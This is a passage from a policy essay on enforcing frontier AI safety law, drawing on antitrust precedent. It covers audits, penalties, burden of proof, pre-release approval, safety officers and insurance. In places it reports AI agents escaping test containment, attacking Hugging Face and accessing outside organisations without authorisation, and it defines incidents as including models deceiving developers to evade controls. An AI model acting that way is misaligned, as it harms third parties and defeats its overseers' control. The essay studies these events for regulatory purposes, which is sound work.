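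A clause on who chooses the auditor could read: "The regulator keeps a list of qualified auditors and assigns one to each developer at random for two years. The developer may object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the regulator decides whether the objection is valid."

The consulting firm with the former manager would fail the conflict-of-interest test. The two-year limit also makes it harder for an auditor to become too friendly with the developer. A developer could slow the process by objecting to every proposed auditor, so the regulator would need to rule on objections quickly.

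"Developers pay into a fund run by the regulator. The fund pays each auditor a fee fixed in advance. An auditor may not accept other paid work from a developer during the audit or for a year afterwards."

This follows the Gujarat experiment and adds a limit on later work, because a fixed fee does little good if the auditor hopes for a much larger consulting contract. The limit would deter some large firms that sell many services to AI companies, which might leave too few auditors.

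*Access.* "Within 14 days, the developer must give the auditor at least the same access to models, records and staff as its own safety team has. This includes models used only inside the company. The auditor may ask the regulator to order further access, and must list every refusal in its report."

A right to the same access as the developer's own safety team is easier to check than a right to "adequate" access. On its own, however, it would reward a developer for withholding information from that team, so the auditor also needs a way to request more access.

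*Scope.* "The auditor decides what to examine, but it must at least report whether the developer has followed its safety framework, whether its public statements about risk match its internal ones, and what dangers the developer's own tests missed. A second team must repeat a random tenth of the auditor's checks."

METR was able to make this comparison of public and internal statements with Anthropic's August report. The last sentence adds a back-check, in which a second team repeats a randomly chosen tenth of the auditor's checks. If the auditor has falsified ten results, the second team has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of repeating at least one of them. Repeating a fifth of the checks would raise that chance to about 89%, at roughly twice the cost.

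*Publication.* "The auditor publishes its report without the developer's approval. The developer may ask the regulator to remove trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker or speed up dangerous research. The regulator always receives the full report and must decide on the request within 14 days."

Under this clause, Anthropic could still redact METR's evidence for the same reason, but it would have to persuade the regulator first. A cautious regulator might approve nearly every request, and the public would then see little more than it does now, but at least one public body would have read the evidence.

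*Deadlines.* "The auditor must publish its first report within six months of its appointment and another every six months after that. It must tell the regulator about any urgent danger within 24 hours."

A developer could release several models in the six months between reports. A shorter interval would leave less time for careful work, so urgent dangers need a separate deadline.

A rule requiring developers to act on audit findings could read: "If the auditor reports a serious fault, the developer must correct it within 30 days or ask the regulator to overrule the auditor. Until the auditor confirms the correction or the regulator overrules the finding, the developer may not release the affected model or extend its use within the company."

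Without this clause, a developer could publish a damning report and change nothing. But the clause would also mean that an auditor's opinion could delay a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which would give the developer much more reason to pressure the auditor. A nervous auditor might then call serious faults minor, though the back-checks would catch some of this. The regulator would also have to define a "serious fault" in advance, with examples, or each report would start an argument like the one over "long-range autonomy".

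The six companies could adopt some of this without waiting for a law. They could give their new auditors a deadline, the same access as their own safety teams and the right to publish. They could also pay into a common fund and let an independent board assign the auditors, although each company would have to accept an auditor it had not picked.

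## Penalties, proof and delay

An auditor can publicly report that a developer broke its promises, but only a court or regulator can penalize the developer. The threat of a penalty is weak if the penalty is small. It may also be weak if the penalty is large but the authority struggles to prove its case or needs four years to finish it.

### The maximum penalties

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

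The table compares the largest penalties under four laws for an example company that earned $40 billion in the previous year. The Digital Markets Act does not cover companies just for developing AI, but it shows how large a penalty EU lawmakers have been willing to threaten.

| Law | Maximum for one violation | For the $40 billion company | Payments for each day of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | None |
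| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | $1,000, for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | No rate set |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for some repeat violations | $4 billion or $8 billion | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

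New York's daily payment applies only to a filing that identifies the company and its owners, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The AI Act's fines became available on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The American penalties were originally larger. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximums by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois has since adopted New York's reduced amounts in a law that mostly takes effect in January 2027, according to the law-firm blog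 WSGR Data Advisor.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, and the maximum would have risen as models became more expensive.

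SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that section.

The number of violations a court counts can matter more than the maximum penalty for each. In its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. But under the same unfair competition law, California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic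 implants, because the courts counted each misleading communication separately. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month commits one violation or 30.

The EU's percentages avoid that problem, but they are weaker against a fast-growing company because the AI Act applies them to revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would have given a maximum fine of $168 million, which is less than Anthropic took in per day a year later.

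Authorities also rarely impose the maximum penalty. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue. It could have imposed a fine of up to roughly $39 billion.

### How each type of penalty changes the calculation

Suppose the $40 billion company earns an extra $20 million a month by leaving out a required safeguard that would slow its service. The authority has a 50% chance of winning its case. It rules after one year, and if the company loses, the company can continue the violation for another year while it appeals. Without any penalty, the company would earn $480 million from the violation over the two years.

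| Penalty if the authority wins | Company's expected gain from the violation |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $479.5 million |
| Fine of 0.15% of turnover ($60 million) | $450 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) | Loss of $120 million |
| Surrender of everything the violation earned | $240 million |
| $1 million a day after the ruling, up to $50 million | $455 million |
| $1 million a day after the ruling, with no limit | $360 million |

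Only the maximum AI Act fine gives the company a reason to obey from the start. If the penalty is just to surrender the gains from a violation, a company that expects to lose only half the time still expects to profit. The authority would have to take twice the gains to eliminate that expected profit.

Unlimited daily payments deter the company less at the outset, but unlike the fines, they give it a reason to stop after the ruling. Each further month then earns the company $20 million and costs it about $30 million, so it does better to stop at once. With the $50 million limit, it pays and continues. An authority that wants to discourage violations and also end them quickly therefore needs both a large fine and daily payments.

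### Apple in the Netherlands and Microsoft in Brussels

In 2021, the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps in its Dutch App Store use other payment systems. Apple had until 15 January 2022 to comply. After that, it would owe €5 million for each week it failed to do so, up to €50 million.

Apple responded by allowing other payment systems only in a separate version of an app, and it charged a 27% commission on those payments. The authority decided that this did not comply and kept imposing penalty payments until they reached the €50 million limit in late March. It then said it might issue a new order with further payments, and in June it announced that Apple had changed its terms enough to comply. Apple dropped the requirement for a separate app but kept the 27% commission.

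The payments probably cost far more than Apple could earn from Dutch dating apps. Match Group, which owns Tinder, had worldwide revenue of about $3 billion in 2021. If Apple had taken a 30% commission on all of it, and Dutch customers had accounted for 3% of it, Apple would have earned about half a million dollars a week from them. Other dating apps would have added to that, but surely not tenfold. Apple's willingness to pay anyway suggests that it was protecting its terms in larger markets or believed it was already complying. In either case, because of the limit, Apple knew in advance the most that holding out would cost.

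The Commission imposed daily penalties on Microsoft in the dispute over technical documents for rival server makers. In July 2006 it charged Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, and threatened to double the rate. Microsoft complied in October 2007, 22 months after the penalties began to accrue. The Commission later charged it another €899 million for the rest of the period, but a court reduced this to €860 million. In total, the penalties came to more than twice the original fine.

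The penalties may have led Microsoft to assign hundreds of people to the task, but the company couldn't quickly produce technical records it had never kept. Neither case shows that periodic payments work fast. The Dutch case suggests that they need a high enough limit, or none, and that the authority should base the rate on what the company stands to gain worldwide, not only in the country concerned.

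### Taking away the head start

California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, a remedy SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody was paying for their answers. OpenAI's gain, if it had one, was probably faster or cheaper research.

Delaying a developer's next release may be easier than setting a financial penalty for a skipped safety test. If a developer released a model 30 days early by skipping a required test, a court could make it hold back its next model for 30 days after that model was ready. The court would not have to estimate what the head start was worth, and the penalty would be larger when early release was more valuable. However, customers would also have to wait, and a developer could announce a false release date so that the delay ran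 while it was still finishing the model. The authority would need internal records to know when the model was ready.

### Who has to prove what

Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove a violation, presumably to the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. That is easier to meet than the "clear and convincing evidence" standard for civil contempt, but the company holds most of the evidence.

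California's case against OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the obstruction accusation, and a company can have good reasons to redact a document, such as keeping a security flaw secret.

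Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act puts more of the work of proving compliance on the company by requiring a gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies. When Apple claimed that its restrictions on links protected users, the Commission could reject the claim because Apple had not shown that the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. The American judge needed a second hearing and Apple's internal documents to reject a similar claim.

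A duty to demonstrate compliance matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a developer says it tested a model for hacking ability in March but has no record of the test. An attorney general who has to prove the test never happened will probably lose. If the developer has to prove it did happen, the developer will probably lose, and it will keep better records next time.

Moving the burden of proof to the developer makes less difference when both sides have the same uncertain evidence. In the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods, if the evidence pointed to a 40% chance that it could, an attorney general who had to show that this was more likely than not would lose. OpenAI would still win if it had to prove the opposite by the same standard, since the chance that the model lacked the ability would be 60%. The result would change only if the law demanded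 more certainty from the developer, such as a 90% chance that the model lacked the ability. Courts don't usually attach numbers to standards of proof, but lawmakers who want caution about dangerous abilities have to raise the standard as well as move the burden.

The EU AI Act puts some of the burden of proof on providers, because those that do not adhere to the code of practice must show that they comply in some other way. But the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. It urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

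California's SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower cases, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but it does not do so for the safety duties themselves.

### Legal limits on shifting the burden

European courts treat large competition fines as similar to criminal penalties, so a company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. Authorities can rely on presumptions, but the company must have a fair chance to rebut them. The EU's top court held in *Orkem* (1989) that the European Commission can demand documents and factual answers but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law.

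American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which makes it easier for a state to demand their records. The First Amendment makes it harder to force them to publish their opinions. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could raise the same objection to a duty to publish its judgement of its models' dangers. The objection would be weaker against a duty to give test records to a regulator.

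No developer can prove that a model will never cause a disaster, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A narrower presumption could read: "The developer must keep a record of every required test, including the date and the version of the model. If it does not produce the record within 14 days of a request, a court will presume that it did not carry out the test, unless the developer proves otherwise."

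This rule concerns a fact that the developer knows and can easily record. A developer that lost its records in a fire could still call the engineers who ran the test as witnesses. The rule would not stop a developer from running and recording a test that it had made too easy, so a measurable outcome, such as comparison with an outside team's results, would still be necessary.

### Slow cases and fast releases

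According to Wolters Kluwer, EU antitrust cases took about 45 months on average when they ended in prohibition decisions and about 26 when they ended in commitments. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. At that pace of one release every three and a half months, it would release about 13 models during an average prohibition case and about seven during an average commitments case.

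By the time a court rules, hardly anyone may be using the model that started the case. The ruling could still be useful if it concerned a practice, such as how the developer contains its models during tests, because the developer may use the same practice with later models. An order limited to one named model would probably be useless.

AI cases need not take as long as antitrust cases. An antitrust authority often has to define a market and work out how the conduct affected it, which is much harder than proving that a safety report is missing. California sued OpenAI only about four months after the Hugging Face attack. But a case can last for years after it is filed. Epic sued Apple in 2020, and the parties will argue before the Supreme Court in January 2027 about whether Apple disobeyed the resulting order.

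An authority can sometimes act before it finishes a case. Under Article 8 of the EU's antitrust regulation, the Commission can order interim measures if it finds a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In October 2019 it ordered Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms, less than four months after opening the case. It had last used the power 18 years earlier. The EU study recommends using interim measures more often in urgent cases. It also proposes deciding first whether a company broke the law and choosing the remedy later, so that a dispute over the remedy does not delay the finding.

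Interim measures seem well suited to AI safety, where the damage may be irreversible. But the authority has to act on incomplete evidence, so it will sometimes stop a harmless product. A short time limit would reduce the harm from these mistakes. For example, a court could suspend one use of a model for 21 days and extend the suspension only if the regulator produced new evidence.

### Automatic consequences

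The amended Live Nation decree sets a penalty of $1 million for each violation. Only the amount is automatic, although the Justice Department describes the penalty itself that way. Someone still has to prove that Live Nation retaliated against a venue, and the company can dispute every incident.

A penalty can take effect sooner if it depends on something nobody can seriously dispute, such as a date. A law could require a developer to pay $1 million for each day that a new model is publicly available without its safety report. Google published the first safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, so it would have owed about $21 million under such a rule. SB 53 caps the penalty for a late report at $1 million. If a court treated the delay as one violation, the maximum would be the same for three months as for three days.

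A similar rule could bar a developer from releasing another model until it answers a regulator's overdue request for records. The developer would then have a reason to answer quickly, especially when it had a valuable model ready. The developer should be able to ask a judge to suspend the ban within a day or two, because a regulator could demand far too much or make a mistake.

Automatic penalties work poorly for questions of judgement, such as whether a model is dangerous or a safeguard is adequate. A company that lost $1 million a day over every disagreement with a regulator would have little chance to show that the regulator was wrong.

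### Who enforces the AI laws

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February 2026, the attorney general's office announced an AI oversight programme with investigators, lawyers and subpoena power, according to *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026). The programme's size does not appear to be public. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides the attorney general, some of whom presumably have other cases.

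New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. From then, the new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to impose the $1,000 daily payment after a hearing. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, which will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. WSGR Data Advisor reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but said the audit duty might make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a challenge.

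In the EU, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The American technical committee that checked Microsoft's documents had 40 people for one company. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help a small staff decide where to look.

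### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests.

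The Commission then turned to the summer's accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By late November, it had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed.

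The Commission may lack authority over some of these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. The Commission could argue that the other model was already on the market, or that an attack on a real company is no longer a test. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (Gao Ya, writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026).

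California announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. By early December 2026, neither the Commission's AI Office nor California appeared to have publicly announced a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or SB 53. Four months is too short to call the EU's enforcement weak, though the open letter calls for the Commission to use its full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market.

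Congress could add a federal enforcer. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. One violation that continued for a year could cost a company about $91 million. That would be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum penalty, but still a small sum for a company that earns billions of dollars each month.

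### Whether heavy penalties discourage disclosure

A developer that expects a large fine for an accident has a reason not to report it, and SB 53 depends on developers for information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. A penalty that halved the number of incident reports could therefore do more harm than good.

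The size of the penalty matters less here than what triggers it. Suppose reporting an accident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and legal trouble. If the developer hides the accident, it has a 20% chance of being caught, in which case it would lose the same $10 million and also pay a penalty for hiding it. Reporting would cost less on average only if that penalty exceeded $40 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the developer would have a financial reason to report only accidents that cost it less than $250,000 to disclose.

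A heavier penalty for concealment therefore encourages disclosure, while a heavier penalty for the accident discourages it. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for failing to report an incident and for failing to follow a framework, so a developer has little reason to confess. According to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, however, incident reports are protected from public records requests, which makes reporting less risky.

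Antitrust enforcers have combined heavy penalties with incentives to disclose for decades. The US Justice Department offers immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. After it made the offer more certain and generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Severe penalties make immunity more valuable, but cartel members also fear that another member will confess first. A developer has less to fear if no one else knows about its violation. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and victims such as Hugging Face can create some of the same pressure to confess.

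Aviation has a closer equivalent. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI law could similarly waive the penalty for an unintended failure that a developer reports promptly and in full, but keep a large penalty for hiding one.

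The objection still has some force, because a waiver under one law may not protect a developer under another. California's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own admission of how often it lost control of its agents, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. A law could stop officials from using a mandatory incident report as evidence in a penalty case, but still let them use the company's underlying records. If those records were protected too, a developer could keep evidence of its worst conduct out of court by reporting it.

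Heavy penalties could also give companies more reason to promise little in their safety frameworks. Lawmakers could reserve the largest fines for concealment, false statements and breaches of duties that the law itself defines, and set smaller fines for missing voluntary targets that go beyond the legal minimum.

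## Rules that depend less on the company's cooperation, and where the antitrust comparison fails

An authority needs fines, monitors and rules of proof because the company it supervises still has a reason to evade its obligations. Structural remedies in antitrust, such as breaking up a company, are meant to remove that reason, but breaking up an AI developer would leave its models as dangerous as before. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a rule that takes a decision away from the people who profit from it, or makes them pay for the risk in advance.

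Such a rule would still need some supervision, as structural remedies do. Bougette and Marty, citing the 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T, note that these remedies need considerable monitoring and often lead to extensive litigation.

### Approval before release

A law could make developers wait for official approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must with new medicines. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. In September 2026, senators negotiating a bill wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to let the government set binding safety standards and to make independent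 audits compulsory.

Requiring approval takes away the developer's freedom to decide that a model is safe enough. It also makes delay hurt the developer. Under SB 53, a developer can sell a model while officials argue about whether it complied, but if it needed approval, it would earn nothing from selling the model until the argument ended.

The developer would still supply most of the evidence. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only during official tests, and regulators approved them. An AI developer could submit a more cautious version of its model than the one customers would get. It could also use the model inside the company for months without approval. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule about release would not have stopped it.

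Officials may also use the power badly. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that restricted access to a new AI model. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan complaining that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have it, with "No law. No process." In August, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's reviews of new models as unpredictable and its standards as opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Warner. Under such a system, a company might gain more by befriending officials than by making its model safer. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce that danger.

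### The bill blocked in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, the day AI executives signed the White House Accord, Democratic Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a milder form of review, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

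Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

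Two earlier Senate bills would also have made developers hand over models before release. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the first in 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it. Warner introduced the second in July 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* gives its terms.

| Bill | What the developer must do before release | Penalty |
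|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Submit the model to a Department of Energy testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July 2026) | Give the National Security Agency the model's weights at least 21 days ahead | At least $100,000 a day while the model remains available |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (September 2026) | Give the AI Safety Board access at least 45 days ahead | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

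Giving the board access to a model before release is a weaker safeguard than requiring the board's approval. Unless the board could also stop a release, a developer could hand over a model on 1 March and start selling it on 15 April, whatever the board had found. If the model broke the board's standards, the developer would risk a fine.

Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". The effect of that role would depend on who had to go to the judge. If the board needed a judge's permission to stop a release, the model could go on sale while the board gathered its evidence. Requiring the developer to ask a judge to overrule the board would instead keep the model off the market until the judge ruled.

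Cruz also argued that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and that Congress should not legislate hastily. The complaint about haste is fair, because the bill did not have a number yet. But one senator's objection doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill, and Hawley had called for compulsory testing in a newspaper article the same day.

Talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Earlier in the month, Republican John Kennedy had also failed to advance an AI "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026).

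### A halt until the developer acts

A law can also bar a developer from releasing a model until it has taken certain steps, without requiring an official to judge whether the model is safe. American merger law has worked this way since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the companies generally cannot merge until 30 days after they have supplied them, so a company that answers slowly delays its own deal.

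Google had no such reason to hurry in the search case. A month after the technical committee asked to interview an employee, Google had not named anyone. Under a rule like the one for mergers, an AI developer that took a month to answer its auditor would have to delay its next model's release by a month.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers of models above a set computing threshold would have to submit them for testing before putting them on the market. Officials could easily check that a developer had submitted its model. But if developers only have to take part in the tests, a model that did badly could still go on sale.

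A developer could also meet a condition in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by sending its auditor two million pages with the important one near the end. Merger lawyers argue about whether a company has really answered a request, and lawyers in AI cases would do the same.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, has the opposite default. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it. These limits protect developers from a suspension that continues only because officials haven't lifted it, but they would also let a developer resume work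 if officials were too busy to renew the order or lacked the evidence to do so.

Under a halt by default, the developer has to wait when the regulator is slow, and the wait could be long because the EU's evaluation unit has only 36 staff. Merger law again offers a sensible compromise. Merging companies must wait until they have handed over the required documents, but they may then go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

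### Safety staff who can refuse

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite, proposes "enforced self-regulation", which uses a company's expertise without relying on its managers' goodwill. The company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the company's compliance staff enforce them. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator.

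The law could require an AI developer's head of safety to approve each release and to tell the regulator within 24 hours if the chief executive overruled a refusal. Product managers could then no longer settle a disagreement about safety in private. American drug factories already have a similar safeguard in quality control units, which have the authority to reject any batch. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. The committee's deliberations are private, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it uses that power.

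The company would still choose and pay the head of safety. It could appoint someone agreeable, give the safety team too few people to test anything properly, or pay the head of safety in shares that lose value when a launch is delayed. Lawmakers could ban payment in shares and require the regulator's consent for dismissal. EU privacy law already forbids companies from dismissing data protection officers for doing their jobs. However, no law could easily stop colleagues from making an obstructive head of safety miserable.

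### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets a developer make its own decisions but makes it pay for the harm they cause. Hawley said in September 2026 that he planned a bill on AI companies' liability. A House Democrat has also published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, and that doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it earns by skipping the safeguard.

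Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An insurer would charge a careless developer more and could insist on inspecting its safeguards. The managers who took the risk would then see some of its cost in the same year's accounts.

No insurer could cover $10 trillion, however. American nuclear power stations must carry insurance, and the industry's combined pool for one accident is roughly $16 billion. That much cover would hardly reduce a trillion-dollar developer's potential losses, so most of the benefit would come from insurers' inspections and premiums. Weil therefore also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If 100 accidents like the Hugging Face attack happened for every disaster costing $1 trillion, damages of $10 billion per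 accident would make developers pay the disaster's full expected cost. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a court's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, buy an insurance policy that excludes the accidents people worry about most, or choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would have more reason to check the developer closely than the auditors in Gujarat had, but one whose policy capped its losses might prefer keeping the customer to checking closely.

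### Which antitrust lessons survive

Most antitrust orders bind a company that the authority already suspects of breaking the law. Such companies may be unusually willing to evade rules, so the antitrust record probably overstates how often AI developers would do so. But preventive rules are also vulnerable to evasion. The 2010 Live Nation decree was meant to prevent harm from a new merger, and the Justice Department later alleged repeated violations. The difference matters more for drafting, because a judge who has read a company's files can ban the tactics it has already used, whereas lawmakers writing AI rules have to guess which tactics developers will use. They should therefore rely less on lists of forbidden tactics and more on measurable outcomes.

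Antitrust authorities also get a lot of help from companies like Epic, DuckDuckGo and SeatGeek, which knew their industries and had money at stake, so they noticed what Apple, Google and Live Nation were doing and complained. The victims of an AI accident may know much less. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI announced it five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If a model nearly causes a disaster, the people it endangered may never find out. An AI regulator therefore can't wait for complaints, and it needs auditors with their own access even more than a competition authority needs monitors.

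Ayres and Braithwaite suggest another substitute, "tripartism", in which public-interest groups would see the same information as the regulator and could take a company to court themselves. The Midas Project already does part of this using only what OpenAI publishes. It might find more with the regulator's access, but each group given access could also leak the information.

When disasters are rare, it is hard to know whether a rule prevents them. Suppose five developers follow a new safety rule for four years without a catastrophe. If the rule had no effect and each developer had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a clean record would still be 67% likely. If the rule cut that chance to 0.5%, a clean record would be 90% likely, which is only about 1.4 times as likely. The EU study's distinction between implementation and effectiveness still applies, but regulators would have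 to judge effectiveness from smaller events, such as escapes from tests.

They can do that only if developers report those events. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would help because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm. Those three cover unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, partly because it sets stricter conditions for what counts as an incident.

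Finally, AI developers bear some of the risk themselves. An AI catastrophe would affect an AI company's executives along with everyone else, whereas Apple loses nothing if its links are awkward. According to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), technology executives were calling for regulation in September 2026 while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Regulators can probably expect more real cooperation from these companies than the Commission got from Microsoft.

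Shared risk is not enough, though, because the developer in the insurance example had $1 trillion at stake and still gained by skipping the safeguard. The developer might also fear that a competitor would skip it first. A rule that binds every developer removes that fear, so a company can sincerely support one, but it may still prefer a weak rule. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating the industry specified how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than test methods, danger thresholds or who would assess the models. As with antitrust commitments, someone other than the company needs to approve the rule's wording.

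### What strict rules cost

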